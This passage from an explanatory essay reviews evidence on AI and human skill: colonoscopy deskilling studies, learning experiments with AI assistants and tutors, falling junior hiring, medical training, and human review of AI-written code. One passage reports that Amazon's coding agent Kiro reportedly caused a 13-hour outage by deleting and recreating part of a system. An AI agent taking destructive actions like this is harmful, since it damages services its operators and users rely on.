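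The less experienced doctors' combined detection rate misleadingly suggests that they kept more than half of their improvement after losing the software, because some doctors did far more procedures than others. Three did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, while two who found polyps in more than 40% of their patients did over half of the group's total. If every doctor counts equally, the group's average falls slightly, from 31.8% before AI to 30.1% afterwards. The statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34, so their detection rate could have fallen by almost five percentage points or risen by almost seven.

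The patients also changed. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes would tend to raise the detection rate. The odds ratios for the last phase are not adjusted for such differences.

### Why the results differ

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors excludes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate, but a loss of two to five points fits both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two odds ratios about 7% of the time. The results from Pedersen and colleagues therefore cast doubt on a large and lasting loss but do not rule out a smaller one.

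The studies also tested different conditions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI while they are used to having it, then recover once it has been removed. Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterologist at the University of Oslo, co-wrote both studies, so this explanation does not come from a rival group. But the explanation doesn't account for the Japanese findings, because the centre there kept using AI throughout.

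The size of the polyps may also matter. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mostly small ones. The measure used in Norway excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline if a doctor there stopped noticing them.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors in the study disliked its sound. Doctors who ignored the software would have no reason to get worse without it. The clinics also used different products, Olympus's in Poland and Medtronic's in Norway, though Pedersen and colleagues cite research that found only minor differences between products.

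Averaging the results would not resolve this, because the average would combine the effect of a day without AI with the effect of giving up AI.

### Waiting for the box

In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov (2025), gastroenterologists in Israel, suggest that doctors using AI may start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They cite a 2022 experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues, who tracked doctors' eye movements. With AI on, the doctors' gaze travelled a shorter distance across the image, and they more often mistook normal lining for a polyp.

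This is plausible, but Troya's experiment measured what doctors do while the software is running. Looking around less may even be sensible then, if the software is checking the rest of the screen. To explain the Polish result, the habit would have to persist on days when doctors know that no box will appear, which the experiment did not test. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment on mammograms in which people detected less when they expected help from a computer, but the Polish doctors could see that their software was off.

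Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing in the same journal, offer a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. If that had happened in Poland, better exposure might have raised detection on days with AI. Detection didn't rise above its old level, though the extra effort could have helped in ways the study did not measure. For example, the adenoma detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer.

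Skill decay in the strict sense, a loss through disuse, is the least likely explanation, because the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later procedures without AI. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes a much clearer case of such decay. A group of accountants had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

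If the fall in detection in the Polish study was real, it probably had more to do with doctors' vigilance than with their ability. "Automation blindness", the term Doctorow's book links to the study, may therefore be more accurate than "deskilling". A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the remedy differs. A doctor who has forgotten how to recognise a polyp needs retraining, whereas one who has stopped searching may only need to notice that the software is off and slow down.

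### Training advice and doctors' fears

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its advice in December 2025. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements, each of which at least 90% of the experts who voted on it accepted:

- Doctors need basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI.
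- They should understand the main concepts behind it.
- Training programmes should include practice with approved systems.
- Doctors should know about biases such as deferring to the machine or dismissing it after one mistake.
- They should learn not to rely on AI alone for decisions.
- Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

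These are expert opinions, because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. It could not say when trainees should start using AI, and it concedes there is no established way to eliminate the biases.

Monitoring is the most useful item on the list, but a clinic would struggle to detect a problem in any one doctor. After 100 colonoscopies, a detection rate of 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A clinic would need about 820 unaided procedures before introducing AI and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A large clinic could reach those numbers by pooling its doctors' results, as long as it kept doing some procedures without AI. Mori and colleagues also suggest that clinics might need a period without the software to measure its effect on doctors, and might stop using it if the results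 were bad.

Both letters recommend regular sessions with the software off, much as some pilots practise flying by hand. But the Polish clinics already had days without AI, and the doctors did worse on those days. If AI caused the fall, the days without it did not prevent the fall. The sessions might need something more, such as feedback on what the doctor missed. According to Siddique, the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of AI in colonoscopy but changed it after public comments and now makes no recommendation.

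The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells information and software to hospitals. In the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling, as were 68% of a separate group of patients.

The share of doctors who are concerned depends on the question. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) put it at 88% of physicians, including those who were only mildly concerned. Diagnostic Imaging reported another survey of clinicians in which 39% expressed concern about over-reliance and a loss of skills. None of these surveys measured skills, and most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and note-taking software rather than polyp detectors. The American Medical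 Association found more concern among doctors with less than ten years in practice, who still have more of their training to protect and longer careers ahead.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. Randomising the doctors is essential. Earlier trials mostly randomised patients, which shows whether AI helps during an examination but not how using it affects the doctor.

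Such a trial could begin by measuring each doctor's polyp detection rate without AI for several months. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would then use the software on most days, and the other half would continue without it. The AI group would also have regular days without the software, and the researchers would compare the two groups on those days. Both groups would work in the same clinics in the same months, so a busy winter or a change in the waiting list would affect them equally. The researchers would also have to assign patients to doctors at random, so that neither group got easier cases.

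Next, the first group would stop using the software and the second would start. If the first group had got worse with the software but recovered within weeks of stopping, the cause would probably be a habit of attention. If their performance had declined over months of use and stayed low after they stopped, that would look much more like a loss of skill. The researchers should time each examination and track some doctors' eyes on days without AI, to see whether they were hurrying or searching less. They should also count large adenomas and serrated lesions separately, in case the total hides a loss that matters more to patients.

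The trial would have to be large. If all doctors had the same detection rate, it would take about 820 unaided procedures in each group to detect a six-point loss and more than 3,400 to detect a three-point loss. But the experienced Norwegian doctors' rates ranged from 12% to 37% before AI, so the trial would need dozens of doctors as well as thousands of patients.

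## What beginners learn when AI helps them

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps long before they had the software. Beginners who have AI from the first day may not learn the work at all, a risk called never-skilling. Most experiments on this last about an hour. They suggest that people learn less from a task when they let AI do it, but that people who use AI for explanations can learn as much as they would have alone, and sometimes more.

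### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program work on one job while it waits for another. None of them had used Trio before, but they were beginners only in that sense, since more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

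Participants first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, then wrote code to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone had 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. The researchers paid each participant a flat $150 and told everyone to work as fast as possible.

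Participants took a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI. Its 14 questions covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 17%, but their paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. In either case the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a typical member of the AI group scored below roughly three in four of those who had worked without AI. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

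The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. We don't know how much longer those four would have needed, so the assistant may have saved more time than the difference between the averages.

The programmers without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes that teach nothing. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out the word "await", which means that part of the program never runs. Fixing that requires some grasp of how the library schedules its work. The two groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check AI-written code.

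### Six ways to use an assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
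| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. The time difference would probably be larger with coding agents, which have since replaced chat assistants for much of this work, because an agent can finish both tasks while the programmer does something else.

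These groups are very small, and nobody assigned people to them. Programmers who ask about concepts may be better at learning a new library anyway. To find out whether asking about concepts protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask only for explanations.

The participants were free to use the assistant however they liked, or to ignore it, so in Doctorow's terms they were closer to centaurs than reverse centaurs. Half of them still learned little, which supports the worry that giving workers control over a tool won't necessarily preserve their skill. But the researchers had also told them to hurry, which encourages people to hand the work to the assistant. An employer who sets a quota based on AI-assisted speed puts workers under the same pressure every day, and a junior who stops to ask why the code works will fall behind colleagues who don't.

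### When the help disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied how people perform in the minutes after losing access to AI. They paid Americans online to solve fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

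This first experiment was flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers. The control group lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. This experiment is the most trustworthy on fractions, and its effect is small. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the questions and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped more questions.

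As with the programmers, people's results varied with how they used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. Again, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

The experiments don't show that anyone lost the ability to do fractions. The participants had learned them at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't undo that. The control group had just practised on similar problems, while many in the AI group had not, and had suddenly lost help. The experiments therefore measure effort and the shock of losing assistance more than learning. The researchers didn't test anyone hours or days later, so the effect might be gone by the next morning. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers,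 as it usually does at work.

Cheating could also distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help. In an early pilot on a different task, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and they moved to a platform where they could record screens.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a larger trial that tested professionals on work outside their field. In spring 2024, consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) attempted data-science tasks that GPT-4 could not solve alone. Half got ChatGPT and training in how to use it, and the others got training in ordinary resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each of the 487 people who completed the trial did two of the three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. On the coding task, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points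 higher than those without and came close to BCG's own data scientists. On the other two tasks, they scored 20 and 18 points higher.

Everyone then answered five technical questions in a closing survey, without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it earlier did no better or worse than the others. According to BCG (2024), people who had done the coding task scored no higher on the coding question than people who hadn't. A single session seems to have taught neither group enough to show up in five questions. The trial shows that doing a job well with AI doesn't prove you have learned it, but it doesn't show that AI stopped anyone from learning, because the consultants without it scored no higher.

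Another result from the same survey is more worrying for anyone who has to check a machine's work. Consultants read descriptions of several problems and estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. For the four it could not solve, the consultants who had just spent hours using it put its chances five to ten points higher than the others did.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

In all three of those studies, the assistant would do the work if asked. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also tested one that withheld answers, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, and another used a version with instructions from teachers to give hints but not the answer. Both groups did far better than the control group during practice. In the exam that followed, without AI, students who had used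 the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the version that gave hints did about as well as the control group.

The best result for AI tutoring comes from a 2023 Harvard study in which Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. Tests right after each lesson showed that students learned about twice as much from the tutor. It was compared with a strong class, where students already work through problems together while Kestin gives feedback. His colleague Kelly Miller called the course "very, very well taught" (Harvard Gazette, 2024). According to the Hechinger Report, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for class and told it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

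The Harvard tests did measure learning, because students took them unaided on material that was new to them. But they covered only two lessons, and nobody retested the students later. Part of the AI tutor's advantage may have come from letting students work at their own speed, which a good textbook also does. The researchers recommend the tutor mainly for introducing difficult material, so that class time is free for harder problems.

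Results at ordinary schools are much less striking. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In grades chosen at random, students who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a site with exercises, videos and Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which also used maths software.

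Students in the Khanmigo grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. The gains were measured on the district's own end-of-term tests, and this was by far the longest of the experiments and the closest to ordinary schooling. But Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy without AI has produced gains of about the same size, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

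Students hardly used Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reports that many students sent it off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answers. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students did not message it more often.

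Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he "anchors" on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This estimate covers the whole package of exercises, videos and tutor.

### Who makes the attempt

The Turkish students' results fit well with a simple rule that tools prevent learning when they give answers and promote it when they give hints. The rule fits the students in Tennessee less well, because their tutor withheld answers and most of them ignored it.

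Some people also learn from assistants that do give answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an ordinary assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

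Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found similar evidence in a real workplace. They studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents whose software suggested replies while they chatted with customers. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still resolved problems faster than they had before they got it. The agents had apparently learned good answers by reading and sending them, and they could see within moments from each customer's response whether an answer had worked.

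Whether beginners learn seems to depend on whether they still have to think about the problem and find out if they were right. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does these things for them leaves them nothing to learn from. This fits the programmers' errors with Trio. But it is too strong as a general law, because the customer-service agents learned from finished answers, and students have long learned from worked examples.

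Tool design can still help by making the useful behaviour easier. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more with a tool designed for learning than with a plain assistant, though they were tested immediately and the true advantage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.05. The tool's advantage over an AI that only acted as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance. A teacher can require students to use such a tool, but a junior employee with a deadline usually has an AI that finishes the task, and has good reason to let it.

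### Why firms give beginners easy work

In many professions, beginners learn by doing the simple parts of the job under someone who checks them. A new programmer fixes small bugs, and a new lawyer goes through contracts looking for unusual clauses. The work is dull but useful, and mistakes do little harm. After a few hundred ordinary cases, the beginner starts to notice when something is odd, which they will need to do later when they review work by other people or machines.

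The easy work also helps pay for the training. Suppose a junior costs a firm $90,000 a year, including the time seniors spend on corrections, and does routine work worth $70,000. The firm is then paying $20,000 a year for a future expert. If AI can do that routine work for $5,000, hiring the junior saves the firm only $5,000, and the price of the future expert rises to $85,000 a year. The junior may also leave for a competitor once trained, so each firm would rather hire experts trained elsewhere, and if every firm does this, no new experts are trained.

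The damage would take years to appear. For example, a profession of 30,000 experts who each work for 30 years after ten years of training would need 1,000 new experts a year. If employers halved their intake of beginners, the number of experts would stay the same for a decade and then fall by 500 a year. By the time it started to fall, the profession would already be missing 5,000 trainees, and even if employers returned to full hiring immediately, the extra beginners would take ten years to become experts.

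That assumes the profession will still need as many experts and that training them will still take ten years. AI may reduce the need for experts, and the tutoring trials suggest it could also make teaching cheaper. A firm could give beginners old problems with known answers, let them struggle, and have an AI tutor comment on their attempts. The firm would have to pay for this training, which beginners used to get as a by-product of their work.

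Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned more shallowly with AI than they would by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they asked AI how to write something when they would once have asked senior colleagues. They still asked colleagues about business rules and the overall design. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, one participant said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT."

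Interviews like these show how people work and what worries them, but they can't measure how skilled those people are or how skilled they would have become without AI. People can also misjudge how much they have learned. The Turkish students who did worse after using ordinary GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, though Shen and Tamkin's AI users correctly reported that they had.

Experiments that last an hour have the opposite weakness. They compare similar groups, but they don't measure how learning adds up over the thousands of tasks in a career. On Shen and Tamkin's quiz, people with AI scored about three-quarters as high as people without it. If AI let a junior complete 50% more tasks and each one taught three-quarters as much, the junior would learn slightly more in a year. But if each new task requires something the junior failed to learn from the last one, the losses would compound,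 and the junior could learn much less in a year than the quiz suggests. No experiment has followed beginners long enough to show which happens.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% after late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported this in August 2025, using records from ADP, a large payroll company. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid.

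Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found a similar pattern in 2025 in data on 285,000 American firms. They looked for firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI. Six quarters after the change began, these firms employed about 8% fewer juniors than other firms, relative to earlier trends, mostly because they had hired fewer. They had not dismissed more juniors.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and job postings for software developers were already falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Starting in 2022, American tax law made companies spread the cost of developing software over several years instead of deducting it at once, which made programmers more expensive until Congress reversed the rule for domestic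 work in 2025.

The Stanford analysis controls for anything that affects all jobs at a firm equally, so high interest rates alone can't easily explain its result. But a firm under pressure may cut its junior programmers first, with or without AI. The Harvard comparison has a similar problem, because firms that advertise for AI specialists may have been reorganising in other ways.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours by 2024 and could rule out an average change of more than about 1%. This is strong evidence against widespread disruption at the time, but weaker evidence about beginners, because graduates who aren't hired have no pay or hours to measure.

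Evidence from early 2026 points to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, but they found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations. The drop was only just statistically significant.

AI has probably contributed to the fall in hiring, which is steepest among the workers and tasks where you would expect AI to replace people, but nobody has reliably measured how much. Most of these data end in 2025, and AI has become much better at junior programmers' work since then. The supply of future experts depends less on why hiring fell than on whether it recovers. If interest rates caused the slump, hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper, but firms that have handed their routine work to AI have no reason to take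 it back.

### Medical students

A hospital can't stop training doctors the way a software firm can stop hiring juniors. American states require new doctors to complete supervised training before they can practise alone, and the federal government pays for much of it. Medical students are therefore unlikely to lose their training places to AI, but they might lose the practice those places are meant to provide.

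This happened earlier with surgical robots. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee takes part for hours. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments. Matthew Beane, who observed training at American hospitals in the 2010s, found that many trainees spent robotic operations mostly watching. A minority became good at using the robot anyway, often by practising on simulators in their spare time or by operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have. The others qualified with little ability to use it.

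AI could have a similar effect on how students learn diagnosis. A student normally questions and examines a patient, lists the possible causes and defends the list to a senior doctor. If a chatbot supplies the list first, the student only has to judge whether it looks reasonable, which is hard for someone who has never made one. In the Cologne mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most often. Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues discussed never-skilling among medical students in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, as did Yuhe Ke and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Abdulnour and colleagues also described "mis-skilling", in which a student learns the machine's mistakes as facts. They recommended that supervisors ask students for their own diagnosis and the evidence for it before discussing what the AI suggested.

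These articles argue from what doctors know about learning. The colonoscopy studies measured experienced doctors, but these articles have no data on students who trained with AI and then worked without it.

The experiments on medical students mostly test AI as a teacher, and the results are fairly good. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials in which students with no surgical experience practised basic techniques. In one, students with an AI tutor performed better than students with a human tutor, and in another there was no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, which pooled four studies with 268 participants, found that experts rated the AI-taught students slightly higher, by 0.20 points on the rating scale, though the advantage could be as small as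 0.01. Those students also spent more effort on things that weren't part of the skill, such as interpreting the feedback.

An AI tutor can also make students worse at some parts of a task. Researchers at McGill University looked more closely at one of these experiments, a simulated brain operation, and found that the AI had made students safer but slower and less efficient. In a later McGill trial, students did best when a human teacher saw the AI's measurements and decided what to tell them.

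All of this took place on simulators over short periods. It doesn't show whether the students became better surgeons, or what happens to a student who has had AI help with every patient for four years. Researchers could investigate part of that question by comparing American medical schools that brought AI into teaching early with schools that waited, because their students all take the same national licensing exams without AI. But those exams are multiple-choice and computer-based. The national exam in which students examined actors posing as patients ended during the pandemic, so no national score will show whether students are getting worse at examining people.

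## Programmers who review code written by AI

A supervisor can ask medical students to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Programmers increasingly see the AI's solution first and then have to decide whether to approve it. Experiments show that they miss many of the faults in AI-written code, but don't show that they would miss fewer in code written by a colleague. Reviewers also have more code to check, and companies are automating much of the checking.

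### Doctorow's two programmers

In *AI software assistants make the hardest kinds of bugs to spot*, Doctorow (2025) contrasts two programmers. One chooses to use AI for tedious chores, such as writing a web page's style sheets, and can stop using it for any chore it does badly. The other has a boss who hopes to fire colleagues, has raised the workload, and expects AI to make up the difference. This programmer spends the day approving code at the speed the AI writes it.

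The two programmers also check different things. A broken layout is obvious on the screen, but a fault in a billing program may appear only when a customer cancels an order halfway through the month. Giving the second programmer control over the tool would not make that fault easier to see.

Doctorow thinks AI's mistakes are unusually hard to spot because a language model predicts likely text, which makes its wrong code resemble correct code. "You couldn't generate a harder-to-spot bug if you tried," he writes. AI tools also invent library names, and attackers can publish malicious libraries under those names, which is known as "slopsquatting". The malicious library does what the programmer expects, so the program seems to work. But a company that allows only libraries from an approved list can block this attack without relying on reviewers to notice it.

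His explanation is also incomplete, because companies train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests. This may have the same result, because if tests remove the obvious faults, reviewers mostly see the ones that tests miss. But human programmers usually run tests before asking for a review too, so their remaining mistakes should also be less obvious.

### Are AI's mistakes harder to catch?

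A fair test would give reviewers AI-written and human-written code with equally serious faults, hide who wrote which, and compare how many faults they caught in each. Each existing study does only part of this.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers, most of them intermediate, build small Python functions with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

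A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the AI's code had failed its tests in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with each success making people less careful.

The researchers chose these faults themselves and did not include code written by people for comparison. Reviewers also miss many faults in code written by people. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. On average the developers found between two and three, and nobody found all seven.

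Some evidence counts against Doctorow's claim. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), practitioners considered most kinds of AI mistake easy to diagnose, except misread requirements and overlooked special cases. The models in that study are now very old, and newer ones make fewer of the easy mistakes, so the difficult kinds probably make up a larger share of the mistakes reviewers see today. Studies from 2025 disagree about the overall quality of AI code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk security flaws in AI code than in human code, while *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs.

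Reviewers may also look harder at code if they believe that AI wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, who spent up to 60% longer looking at code with an "AI-generated" label. People had written all of the code, and the researchers did not score how many faults the participants found. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 28 developers checked code more and repaired it better when they knew it came from AI. It also warns that an AI label may lose its effect once nearly every change carries one.

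Doctorow is therefore right that people miss many plausible-looking faults, but nobody has shown that AI's faults are the hardest to find. Some engineers do offer a reason why they might be. In blog posts and forum threads analysed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), they complain that AI code is so tidy that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Clumsy code can be a sign that the person who wrote it was struggling, and AI's tidy code doesn't give reviewers that clue.

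### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The best evidence on workload comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when the company reached the target. By then it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

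The number of changes had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. This fits the premise about haste, although the company said it aimed to produce more, not to cut its wage bill. However, changes with the AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than similar changes without it, and drew slightly more comments.

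Under Doctorow's argument, the code should have got worse, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of changes that engineers had to undo fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures are coarse and leave out service failures and code that works today but will be difficult to modify in two years.

In open-source projects, reviewers seem to relax as they get used to AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to AI agents' changes over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This looks like automation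 complacency, but AI agents also improved during 2025, and the study did not measure the code's quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval, but not the predicted lazier wording in reviewers' comments.

By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of agents' changes without human review, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. That developer may have read it carefully, but is less likely than another reviewer to notice a misunderstanding in the instructions.

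### Amazon and the senior engineer's signature

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of AI as "not yet fully established". The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

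Amazon disputes much of this. It told Rogelberg (*'Proceed with caution'*, 2026) that it has no such approval rule, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI-written code caused none of them. Earlier that month, more than 22,000 users had reported problems with its shop, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment". Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites an earlier report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour failure in its cloud business in December by deleting and recreating part of a system. Amazon blamed that failure on people rather than the AI.

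A rule like the reported one could create reverse centaurs, depending on how much time reviewers are given. If a senior engineer is responsible for eight juniors who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews alone would take ten hours a day. The senior engineer could refuse to sign off, but the juniors' work would pile up and everyone would know who was holding it up. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, which would make it harder to find the extra time, though Rogelberg does not say how many of those people reviewed code.

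A rule that makes the person who submits the code answer for it is easier to defend. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners described when they would review AI-written changes. Most wanted a person who had tested the change, could explain it and would maintain it, but did not object to the use of AI itself. The same paper cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 118 with a policy on AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Contributors to these projects usually choose their tools and their pace, so they can check their code before submitting it, much as a lawyer can check a citation before signing. Holding them responsible also protects the reviewer from having to do that checking for them.

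### Engineers' own accounts

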